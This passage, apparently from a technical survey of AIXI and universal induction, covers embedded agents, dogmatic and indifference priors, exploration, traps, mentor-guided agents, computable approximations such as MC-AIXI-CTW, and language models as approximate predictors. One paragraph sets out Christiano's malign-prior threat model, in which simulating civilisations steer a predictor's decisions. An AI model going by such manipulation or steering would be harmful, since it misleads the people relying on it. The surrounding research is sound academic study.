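AIXI's defenders accept this description but doubt that the limitation does much harm, because AIXI can still learn a good deal about its own body. The programs in its mixture take its actions as inputs, so if a motor stops responding, only the programs that describe the fault keep fitting the percepts. AIXI could therefore learn that heat or heavy blows damage its motors, even though it has no hypothesis on which they damage its judgement. Defenders add that people long believed the mind was separate from the body and survived anyway, with pain to warn them about injury. They also note that the usual training of language models does not address embeddedness either.

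This is a reasonable answer for damage that the agent survives. It does not help with the first anvil, unless the agent has already learned from smaller accidents what a large one would do.

### A universal prior on the whole history

Defenders also expect that a small change to AIXI would be enough. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct change, which they call joint AIXI. It uses Solomonoff's distribution to predict the whole sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…, including the agent's actions. To evaluate an action, the agent conditions on having taken it and then plans as AIXI does. It therefore counts its own actions as evidence. Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that this design fails.

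The test environment is about as simple as possible. Actions and percepts are single bits, and each percept copies the action before it. Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to show that for some sequences of actions, the probability that the joint prior gives to the correct percept does not converge to 1. The probability it gives to all the percepts so far, given the actions, falls to zero, whereas in AIXI's own mixture that probability never falls below a fixed positive number.

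Dominance explains the difference, because it bounds the joint prior's loss on actions and percepts together. One hypothesis in this prior is that the actions are coin flips and the percepts copy them. The prior's total prediction loss, in bits, exceeds that of this hypothesis by at most a constant. If the prior predicts the actions half a bit per step better than this hypothesis does, it can lose half a bit per step on the percepts forever without violating the bound. AIXI does not predict its actions, so its bound applies to the percepts alone.

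The designer can partly fix this failure by rescaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols so that they add up to one. The forecasts then become correct in every deterministic environment, whatever the agent does. It follows that the original joint prior fails in the copying environment because it repeatedly gives a substantial probability to no percept arriving, not because it goes on expecting the wrong bit. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the fix extends to random environments, but the question is open.

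Their negative result also assumes that an adversary picks the actions. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose those actions itself, so they have not shown that it fails when it makes its own choices. They conclude that the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's original decision to give environments a separate universal mixture.

In an aside, they describe another mixture over the same programs, whose weights change only in response to percepts. For every sequence of actions, it gives any percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives them, so it learns the copying environment. Its weights follow the same rule as Ortega's. The problem in the copying environment therefore comes from counting actions as evidence, and an agent can have hypotheses about its own actions without counting them that way.

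### Agents that expect others to resemble them

Even so, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* deliberately treats the agent's actions as evidence. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that describes both the agent and its surroundings. The agent updates its beliefs on its actions and percepts, then chooses the policy with the highest expected return according to forecasts that take its own actions as evidence. The reason is that the surroundings may contain similar agents, such as AI systems built from the same base model, so one agent's decision is evidence about what the others will do.

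The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each earns 2, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player earns 0. Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does, so an agent that does not count its own choice as evidence about the other player's choice will defect.

Now suppose the agent gives probability α to the other player being an exact copy of it. If the agent cooperates instead of defecting, the other player's probability of cooperating rises by α. The other player's cooperation is worth 2 whatever the agent does, so by cooperating the agent expects to gain 2α and lose 1. It therefore cooperates if α is above one half.

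Two copies always make the same move, so when the game repeats, each round raises their belief that they are copies. In the table below, the agents care only about the current round, and each assumes that a player who is not a copy would match k rounds of defection with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 2^(−k).

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Belief in a copy, starting at 0.20 | Belief in a copy, starting at 0.05 |
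|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| the limit | agents now cooperate | 0.34 |

The first pair defects three times and then cooperates forever. The second pair defects forever, because a player who always defects explains the record almost as well as a copy does. In this example, cooperation requires an initial α above 1/11.

The prior therefore determines the outcome. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that Ockham's razor favours a large α, since describing two copies takes about half as many bits as describing two different agents of similar complexity. This makes a copy much more likely than any particular complex rival, but α depends on how likely a copy is relative to all possible rivals combined. Their combined weight does not shrink as the agent becomes more complex, so the shorter description does not guarantee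 a large α, whose size depends on the choice of universal machine.

### New kinds of equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers changing its strategy treats the other players' strategies as fixed. In the paper's embedded equilibrium, the player also considers how the others' strategies might differ if it made that change, and all players use the same prior over the possible relations between them. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player relies on its own beliefs, which must match what happens in play.

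The paper proves that its agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium in repeated games where every player sees all the moves. Mutual cooperation between twins is an equilibrium in both new senses, though not a Nash equilibrium. Agents that keep defecting, like the second pair in the table, also approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, so the theorem does not imply that similar agents will cooperate. If the prior treats the agent and its surroundings as independent, the agents behave like ordinary Bayesian planners, and the older result about Nash equilibria applies again.

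Agents that settle on cooperation never test their belief that defecting would make the other player defect. The belief is correct if the other player is a true copy. But a player who cooperates unconditionally would leave exactly the same record, so an agent facing one can hold the false belief forever, earning 2 in each round when it could earn 3 by defecting.

An agent can soundly count its actions as evidence if its hypotheses correctly describe how it comes to act. This condition holds for the twins, because the same program produces both choices. It fails for the two doors, because the hypotheses describe somebody who knows where the prize is, and the agent does not know. Ortega's rule is safe without this condition, but an agent that follows it cannot use its own choice to predict its twin's.

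### What the result assumes

The convergence theorem ensures the condition by assuming a grain of truth, which means that the mixture includes the universe the agent is actually in, including the agent's own planner and prior. Joint AIXI does not satisfy this assumption because its behaviour lies outside its hypothesis class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* satisfies it by using either reflective oracles or a new kind of oracle that answers questions about the mixture's own forecasts. With the new oracle, the agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead before relying on predictions of their later behaviour.

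The prior must also give every action some probability after every history, because otherwise the forecasts for some actions are undefined. As with AIQI, all the agents have to share one oracle, so part of their agreement is built in. The agents are incomputable, and according to the paper, practical approximations will probably lack the grain of truth.

These agents still do not fully solve the anvil problem. The version that plans without limit uses its predictions of percepts but ignores its predictions of its own actions. Like AIXI, it assumes that it will choose as well as possible at every later step. A version that looks one step ahead and then predicts its own behaviour, like Self-AIXI, could in principle foresee that it would act badly after an injury. The paper leaves open how an agent could safely modify its own decision procedure or goals.

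A 2012 proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring embeds the agent most fully in its environment. In the proposal's most extreme version, the agent is just some bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment, so the environment can rewrite the agent at any time. Wyeth and Hutter think this version captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

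## Bad priors: when accurate prediction does not lead to good action

An agent can predict accurately and still act badly. AIXI's forecasts converge to the truth along the history that actually occurs, and so does its estimate of how much reward its own policy will earn. Yet an unlucky choice of universal machine can leave that policy poor forever.

### A belief that the agent never tests

In the example with two levers, L always gives a reward of 0.6, and R always gives either 0 (weight 2/3) or 1 (weight 1/3). An agent with four or more steps left tries R. Suppose we add a third hypothesis, with weight 0.9, that once R is pulled, every reward is 0, including the reward for that pull. The other two weights are scaled down to 1/15 and 1/30.

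| Steps left | L throughout | R first, original hypotheses | R first, with the third hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.53 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.93 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 733 | 73 |

Trying R is now worth a tenth of what it was worth before. Waiting does not help, because no matter when the agent pulls R, it can expect a reward of at most 0.1 per step from then on. It therefore always pulls L, however long its lifetime is.

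All three hypotheses predict that L gives a reward of 0.6, so the agent predicts every reward correctly from the first step and the weights never change. After a million pulls of L, the agent still gives the disaster a probability of 0.9. If R in fact gives a reward of 1, the agent has earned 400,000 less than it would have by pulling R.

The agent with a discount factor of 0.5 also pulled L forever, but planning further ahead would have fixed that. It would not help here, because even an extremely patient agent would try R only if the disaster had a weight below 2/11, or about 0.18.

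### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that a universal prior can have this effect for any computable policy π. The proof uses an environment ν that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

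where ε is a small positive number. Every environment in AIXI's class still has a positive weight, so ξ′ is a universal mixture too.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to every percept, so the odds of ν to ξ stay at 1 to ε and the agent's belief in ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). Deviating from π yields no reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the value of deviating is at most ε/(1 + ε). Following π has the same value under both. As long as that value is above ε, the action π prescribes is the only optimal one.

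In the lever example, π always pulls L and ε is 1/9. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic because the prospect of permanent zero reward makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology. AIXI deviates from π only when it expects little reward from following it. If pulling L gave a reward of less than about 0.036, a patient agent would risk pulling R.

How badly AIXI does depends on the policy π that the prior makes it follow. In the guessing game, a π that gets only every third bit right would make AIXI do worse than random guessing. In a Markov decision process, AIXI can get stuck in any loop that gives some reward. If the agent has a finite lifetime, π need not be computable, because a program can store its actions for the finitely many histories that matter. In that case, for every policy, some universal mixture makes AIXI follow it.

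### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter also construct a prior that makes AIXI indifferent between its actions. Suppose the agent has two actions and acts for m steps. A new machine U′ treats the first m bits of every program as a key and runs the rest on the original machine U. At each step where the key has a 1, U′ replaces the agent's action with the other one before passing it on.

All keys have the same weight, so U receives every sequence of actions with equal weight whatever the agent does. The probabilities of the percepts therefore no longer depend on the agent's actions. For example, with one lever pull remaining, L and R both have an expected reward of about 0.47. All policies have the same expected reward, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

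A predictor that used U′ would also have a problem. Every program for U′ is more than m bits long, so the bound on prediction errors is above m and guarantees nothing in the first m steps. But the predictor can learn after that, while the agent's lifetime ends at step m. The construction also works only for a lifetime fixed in advance, so the theorem would no longer apply if the agent lived longer and kept the same machine.

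### Pareto optimality

Pareto optimality seems not to depend on the choice of machine, because it does not involve weights. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal.

In a small class of environments, Pareto optimality rules out some foolish behaviour. Suppose the class contains only the two original lever environments, and an agent pulls R, receives 0, and keeps pulling R. Switching to L would earn more in one environment and the same in the other, so this policy is not Pareto optimal.

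Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose that some policy π̃ did at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then differ after some history that both can reach. One environment in the class reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. π does better than π̃ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to store only one history and one action.

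The stubborn agent is therefore Pareto optimal in the larger class, which includes a world where R starts to give a reward of 1 forever after a second pull. An agent that does nothing is also Pareto optimal in this class.

### Intelligence relative to a machine

The Legg-Hutter score does depend on weights, so it inherits the problem. Leike and Hutter vary the mixture behind the score and prove three results:

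- An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure based on another. The designer picks a computable policy that scores very badly and gives AIXI a dogmatic prior for it.
- For any fixed AIXI, some measure gives it a score near 0 and gives other policies scores near 1. Nearly all of that measure's weight is on a world where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever.
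- For any computable policy, including "do nothing", some measure puts it within ε of the top score.

They also show that computable policies can come as close as we like to AIXI's score. With γ = 0.99, a policy that took AIXI's actions from a table covering every history of up to 459 steps would score within 0.01 of AIXI, whatever the policy did afterwards.

Leike and Hutter conclude that no optimality result for AIXI is both nontrivial and independent of the choice of universal Turing machine, and that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to that choice. The bad-prior constructions show that universality alone does not prevent AIXI from behaving badly, but they do not show that it would behave badly on an ordinary machine.

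### Why the invariance theorem does not help

The invariance theorem protects a predictor because every percept tests every hypothesis, so even a terrible prior can cause only a limited total error.

An agent's choice also depends on its forecasts for actions it does not take, and it receives no percepts that test those forecasts. In the lever example, the agent's false belief about R keeps it from making the observation that would refute that belief. Bias in the prior can therefore affect every action the agent takes.

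The bias can be small by the usual measure, which is the length of the interpreters between an ordinary machine and a dogmatic one. Leike and Hutter calculate that for ε = 0.01, a 7-bit interpreter is enough for the dogmatic machine to run the ordinary machine's programs. Those 7 bits add only about 5 to the bound on a predictor's total squared error over all time, but the same change can stop an agent from ever exploring.

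This also weakens the proposal to accept only machines with short interpreters on an agreed reference machine. If π is as simple as "always pull L", the interpreters are short in both directions. The indifference prior is easier to exclude, because its machine needs m extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. Leike and Hutter also report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify natural machines by how easily universal machines simulate one another. He looked for a stable distribution over machines, but none exists.

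Even with a natural machine, the universal prior might be "malign", as Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post discussed in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. Some short programs describe simple universes, and some of those universes may contain civilisations that can simulate others. Such a civilisation could reproduce the data that a user of the prior has seen, then change what follows at an important moment to steer the user's decisions. A program for this simulation might be about as short as one for the user's real surroundings. The main reply is that a hypothesis loses weight each time its forecast fails, so the simulators can mislead a predictor only to a limited extent. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, agrees that the predictor should eventually learn that nobody intervenes, but thinks that this could take many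 years. The reply also protects agents less well than predictors, because a false forecast about an action the agent never takes does not reduce the hypothesis's weight. However, Christiano's argument requires a simple universe whose inhabitants evolve quickly, have enormous computing power and care about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

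### Exploration as a repair

Leike and Hutter suggest adding exploration to AIXI, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends the same. Such agents aim for asymptotic optimality, which does not depend on the choice of universal machine because it requires success in every environment of the class. Lattimore and Hutter distinguish two versions. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best value it could still attain approaches zero, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over all steps so far approaches zero. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

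Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it does not, because AIXI eventually stops exploring. This can happen even without a dogmatic prior. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with γ = 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to "forever 0" and 1/4 to "1 from the start", and spreads the rest over later starting steps.

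Trying action 1 at the start is worth about 0.59, so the agent explores. Suppose it tries action 1 again at step 100 and still receives 0. The probability of "never" is now 102/103, and a further attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent sensibly gives up. If action 1 begins to give reward at step 200, the agent will receive half the reward it could from then on.

### Why deterministic agents cannot explore enough

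Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if the discounting is computable. They begin with an environment in which "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. A run of downs is long if it covers more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight. With γ = 0.9, three steps are enough. Each long run would noticeably lower the agent's value, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must make no long runs after some step T.

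They then construct a second environment that is identical until T. After T, once the agent has made a long run of downs, every further down earns a reward of 1. The agent never makes such a run, so it receives the same percepts in both environments and behaves the same way. Its value in the second environment is at most 0.5, while going down from now on would be worth at least 0.75, which leaves a shortfall of at least 0.25 that never disappears.

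If an agent's planning distance grows in proportion to its age, no deterministic policy can meet even the weak standard. An experiment as long as the planning distance then takes up a fixed share of the agent's life, so repeated experiments lower its average value.

A policy that acts partly at random can avoid the strong result because it can explore less and less often without ever stopping. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores about 14 times in the first million steps and 21 times in the first billion. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) used this to show that Inq, which sometimes follows informative expeditions, meets the strong standard that Leike and Hutter had listed as impossible four years earlier.

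Random exploration on a fixed schedule can fail in some environments. Suppose an opportunity appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t has a 29 per cent chance of never exploring at any of these steps. Inq instead explores according to how much it expects to learn. Its prior has finite entropy, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If it kept exploring above some fixed rate, it would gain an infinite amount, so its exploration must fade. By then it has little left to learn about any course of action within its planning horizon.

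Two other agents meet the weak standard. One uses Thompson sampling. It draws an environment from its beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws another. The other agent, Lattimore and Hutter's BayesExp, explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time.

All these methods overcome the dogmatic belief about R. Each time Thompson sampling picks an environment, it has a 1/30 chance of picking the one where R gives a reward of 1, so there is only a 3 per cent chance that it has not tried R after 100 picks. Inq tries R more readily. One pull of R has an expected information gain of 0.21 bits, and a pull of R followed by L identifies the environment with certainty, for a gain of 0.56 bits. With its exploration constant set to 1, Inq pulls R on the first step with a probability of about 0.3, even though it assigns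 a 90 per cent probability to this ending all reward.

### What exploration costs where there are traps

If R does end all reward, Inq has fallen into a trap and, like AIQI in the same position, counts as optimal from then on. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this flaw in both versions of their standard and doubt it can be avoided in environments where mistakes can be irreversible.

In 2020, Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability one, any event either happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or becomes inaccessible to it. They assume that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum of 1, so there is always something better to hope for. An event is inaccessible if no recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed course of action would bring it about with at least some minimum probability. If the event is the agent's destruction,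 the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that is unable to destroy itself incapacitated.

The proof first shows that the agent has to try everything. Suppose that, in some recurring situation, the agent tried a course of action only ten times. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximum reward forever after the eleventh attempt. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that environment too, so it cannot stop at ten attempts, or at any other number. As long as the opportunity keeps arising, it will repeat every dangerous course of action without end. If each attempt carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500 attempts.

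One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from a great height would make it possible to fly. It seemed very unlikely, but never trying might have meant missing out forever, so an asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to jump.

The result applies in a slightly weaker form to agents that meet only the weak standard. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even if the assumption about maximum reward fails. But the theorem gives no time frame, so destruction could be extremely distant. "Incapacitated" is also a strong word for some cases. As Cohen and colleagues point out, a chess program that cannot destroy itself has lost nothing. But they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a huge range of ordinary abilities to be unable to destroy itself, since a person can self-harm even with a pen.

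AIXI's reluctance to explore can be justified. The dogmatic agent is right to avoid R if R is as harmful as it expects and wrong otherwise, but it cannot learn which is true from the percepts it receives from L. Predicting those percepts better would not help, so the agent has to risk trying R or learn about it from someone else.

### Learning from a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its actions when it explores and otherwise maximises expected reward as AIXI does. Mentee keeps separate beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy, and it updates its beliefs about the policy only on actions the mentor chose. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to defer.

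If the planning distance does not keep growing, and Mentee's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's policy, then with probability one Mentee's chance of deferring falls to zero and its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The mentor need not be an expert. In the lever example, a mentor who knows that R gives a reward of 1 would pull it and so refute the dogma, while one who knows that R is deadly would leave it alone. If the mentor out of habit never pulls R, Mentee may never pull it either, and the theorem does not guarantee that Mentee will do better than the mentor.

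Mentee can still enter a trap while exploiting, if it generalises badly from what it has seen. A mentor who could veto dangerous actions as they arose would be better, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that people could always recognise the danger. Someone may avoid a dangerous series of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that fell into one received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Other cells gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, but the nearest was at least five moves from the start. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The other learning agents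 explored until they fell into traps. In the 2019 tests, which had no traps, Inq had matched BayesExp and beaten Thompson sampling in larger grids.

The comparison favours Mentee, since only Mentee had access to a mentor who knew where the traps were. Still, it shows that a mentor whose only skill is avoiding disaster can be enough for an agent that plans well.

How often an agent must ask its mentor for help depends on whether it can learn the mentor's policy. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a problem in which each round has some chance of an irreparable catastrophe, and the agent's score is its probability of surviving every round. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 per round, the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 37 per cent, and for 10,000 rounds it is less than 1 in 20,000. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking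 for Help* (2025) explains that the total extra risk over the whole run must therefore approach zero as the run gets longer, whereas in ordinary learning problems it is enough for the average loss per round to shrink.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm must either keep asking the mentor for help or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in the standard setting, where catastrophes don't occur, their algorithm can also learn it when catastrophes are possible. As the number of rounds grows, its extra risk and the share of rounds in which it asks for help fall to zero.

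## Computable approximations: what prediction and planning cost

Most of the agents discussed so far need unlimited computing power. A real agent has a limited amount, and every forecast and every step of planning uses some of it, so the agent may have to choose what to predict.

### What an algorithm can approach

A program can approach Solomonoff's M but cannot compute it exactly. At stage k, it runs every program of up to k bits for k steps and adds up the weights of those whose output begins with x. The sum rises towards M(x), and the ratio of two such sums converges to M's forecast. The user never knows how accurate the current forecast is, because a short program may be slow. A 10-bit program that takes a billion steps to print x adds about 0.001 to the sum, but only at stage one billion.

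A quantity is limit computable if some program produces a series of guesses that converges to it, with no guarantee of how long that takes. For example, a program can guess whether another program ever halts by answering "no", running it, and switching to "yes" if it halts. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but a "no" could still change after a year of running.

Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that a theoretical ideal should at least be limit computable if it is to guide practical research. M's predictions meet this standard, but Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it for an infinite lifetime, does not meet it on some universal machines.

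Ties between actions are one obstacle. When two actions have exactly the same value, small changes in their estimated values may keep switching the lead between them, so an algorithm that picks the current leader may never settle. Either action would be fine, but the algorithm cannot determine that their values are equal. An agent that accepts a small loss can avoid this by keeping its current choice until another action leads by a clear margin.

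The other obstacle is that Hutter's definition counts a reward only in futures that continue forever, and no algorithm can determine in finite time which ones do. The definition also leads to odd choices. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1, after which the environment stops, while action B gives 0.01 and then 0 forever. Under the definition, A has no value, so the agent chooses B. An agent that counts each reward when it arrives chooses A instead. Its values are also easier to approximate, because looking further ahead can only add to the total.

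With both changes, Leike and Hutter obtain a version of AIXI that is limit computable on every universal machine and whose value in the mixture stays within ε of the best possible. The tolerance ε can shrink to zero over time. Leike also gives a limit-computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal.

No version of AIXI is fully computable. If one were, a computable environment could withhold all reward while AIXI followed its policy, as in Legg's argument about computable policies, and give a reward of 1 forever after any departure. AIXI's expected reward from following its policy would fall close to zero. But the weight it gives this environment would always stay above some fixed minimum, so it would eventually depart from its policy, which is a contradiction.

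Limit computability is also a weak promise. Hutter describes the convergence as extremely slow and of no direct practical use.

### A version with a time limit

Hutter's computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl, searches through all policy programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per move. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect. To exclude inflated estimates, AIXItl admits only programs for which it finds a proof, of limited length, that the estimate never exceeds the program's expected reward in the mixture ξ. It then takes the action with the highest estimate.

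AIXItl always has at least as high a rating as any program it admits. But before its first move it must search for proofs, which takes exponential time. Each move then takes on the order of t · 2^l steps, so with l = 100, a move takes about 10³⁰ times as long as a single program would.

A simpler approach is to limit the running time of the programs in ξ. Hutter reports that this works for sequence prediction but fails for AIXI. AIXItl therefore searches over policies instead of environments. Its candidate programs need not predict percepts, but they must output an estimate of their own reward that is provably not too high.

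### The cost of looking ahead

Planning would take a lot of computation even with a perfect predictor. With 4 actions and 16 percepts, each step of look-ahead multiplies the number of continuations by 64. The table shows how long it would take to examine every continuation at a billion per second.

| Steps ahead | Continuations | Time for one decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 8 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 3 days |
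| 10 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |

If the percept revealed the full state of the environment, the agent could merge all continuations that lead to the same state. With 16 states, planning ten steps ahead would then take only about 10,000 operations. In the general setting, the next percept may depend on the whole history, so the agent cannot safely merge any two continuations.

AIQI predicts its returns, so it doesn't have to search through possible futures. An agent that keeps a percept model has to rely on a small sample of futures, which may miss the important ones.

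### MC-AIXI-CTW

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) introduced the first practical approximation of AIXI. Its agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, keeps AIXI's design but uses a much smaller predictor and searches by sampling.

The predictor uses trees instead of programs. Each tree groups histories by their most recent bits and counts the zeros and ones that have followed each group. After *a* zeros and *b* ones in a group, the tree predicts a 1 with probability (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1). Trees with shorter descriptions have more weight, as shorter programs do in ξ.

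Suppose the trees can use at most one previous bit as context, and the predictor receives 1, 0, 1, 0 after an initial 0. The tree that ignores the previous bit counts two 0s and two 1s, so it assigns probability 0.5 to the next bit being 1. The tree that uses the previous bit counts two 1s and no 0s after a 0, so it assigns probability 2.5/3 ≈ 0.83. The trees start with equal weight, but the second assigned the observed bits six times the probability, so its weight is now 6/7 and the first tree's is 1/7. The predictor therefore assigns probability 6/7 × 0.83 + 1/7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.79 to a 1.

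About 10¹⁸¹ different trees look back at most ten bits. Context tree weighting averages over all of them exactly while updating only 11 nodes per bit, because the trees share branches. As in AIXI, the agent uses its actions as context for predicting percepts but does not count them as evidence.

The agent plans by simulating possible futures, with percepts drawn from the predictor, and averaging their total rewards. It favours actions that did well in earlier simulations but gives a bonus to those it has rarely simulated. It chooses actions at random once a simulation goes beyond the futures it has already explored. With enough simulations, the averages converge to the values that a full look-ahead would give.

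Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small games. For each game, the table lists how much experience and how many simulations per move the agent needed for near-optimal play, and its average reward per step. The last column gives the reward when they kept the predictor but used a simpler planner, which tries each possible first action and then simulates only random moves.

| Game | Steps of experience | Simulations per move | Reward per step | With the simpler planner |
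|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese Maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Three-card poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

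Sampling greatly reduces the computation needed for planning. In Cheese Maze, which has 4 actions and 16 observations, the agent looked eight steps ahead with 500 simulations, whereas a full search would cover at least 2.8 × 10¹⁴ continuations.

A much weaker planner did nearly as well in most of the games (last column), which supports prioritizing prediction. Veness and colleagues suggest that an accurate model mattered more than multi-step planning in such modest tasks.

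Extended Tiger is the exception. A tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent can listen for the tiger only while seated, but must stand up before opening a door. In the simpler planner's simulations, random moves after standing up often open the tiger's door, which carries a penalty of 100, so standing up looks like a mistake. Listening carries a penalty of 1 per step, so the score of −0.97 with this planner suggests that the agent mostly stayed seated. The same predictor scored 3.97 with the better planner.

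Like AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW would in theory explore whenever the information was worth the reward given up to get it. But Veness and colleagues didn't have the computing power for a long enough planning horizon, so they made the agent take random actions during learning.

They also tried a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ states, in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Its memory covered 96 bits, less than four steps of this game. They thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound.

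### Sequence models as universal predictors

Genewein and colleagues wrote in 2026 that practical, scalable algorithms derived from AIXI remain "elusive". Progress on the predictor has instead come from training large neural networks on sequences.

Training can approximate Bayesian prediction without a list of hypotheses. The usual score, log loss, is log₂(1/p) bits when the predictor gave probability p to the symbol that came next. If the training sequences come from a random mix of sources, the Bayesian forecast for that mix has the lowest average loss. In the earlier example with three hypotheses, a network trained on sequences in the same proportions would minimize its average loss by assigning probability 3/4 to another 1 after seeing 111, as Bayes's rule does. If the sequences come from random programs on a universal machine, M's forecast has the lowest average loss.

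Genewein and colleagues argue that training a large model on internet text can count as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) takes a similar view. AIXI's design would turn such a predictor into a general agent by adding explicit planning. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much of this planning current agents already get from the software around them or from further training with rewards.

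Troiani and Murfet connect M to a theory of statistical models that covers neural networks. They compare the length of M's encoding of n independent samples with the total loss of a model's best parameters on those samples. Up to a constant, M's encoding is longer by at most λ ln n nats, where λ measures roughly how many parameters the model effectively uses. For λ = 50 and a million samples, λ ln n is about 1,000 bits for the whole dataset. The result concerns ideal Bayesian averaging over parameters, so it does not show that an ordinary trained network comes close to M.

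A low average loss can also hide serious failures. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) contrasts the strong average performance of approximate predictors with their poor worst-case performance in rare environments. If one training sequence in a million comes from a certain environment, an extra bit of loss per symbol there raises a predictor's average loss by only a millionth of a bit per symbol. That environment may still matter a great deal to an agent, for example if it contains a rare kind of accident.

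The paper's remedy is to add training data for important but underrepresented tasks, including data from a universal machine. Somebody then has to decide which tasks are important, because log loss does not measure a task's importance.

More data cannot eliminate the worst case, because Legg's flipped-sequence argument applies to every computable predictor. A designer could mix the predictor with a rival that confidently predicts the opposite, but *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that the mixture would have a similar rival of its own, and that adding many rivals would make the mixture far slower.

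### What a limited predictor should learn

AIXI's predictor can learn every computable pattern in its percepts. A smaller predictor may be able to learn only some of them, and the selection that minimises log loss may be bad for the agent.

Suppose that at each step a complicated rule determines which of two levers gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0. A panel also shows one of 256 light patterns, which follow a separate rule and never affect the reward. The predictor has enough memory for only one of the rules. An agent that doesn't know the lever rule picks the rewarded lever half the time.

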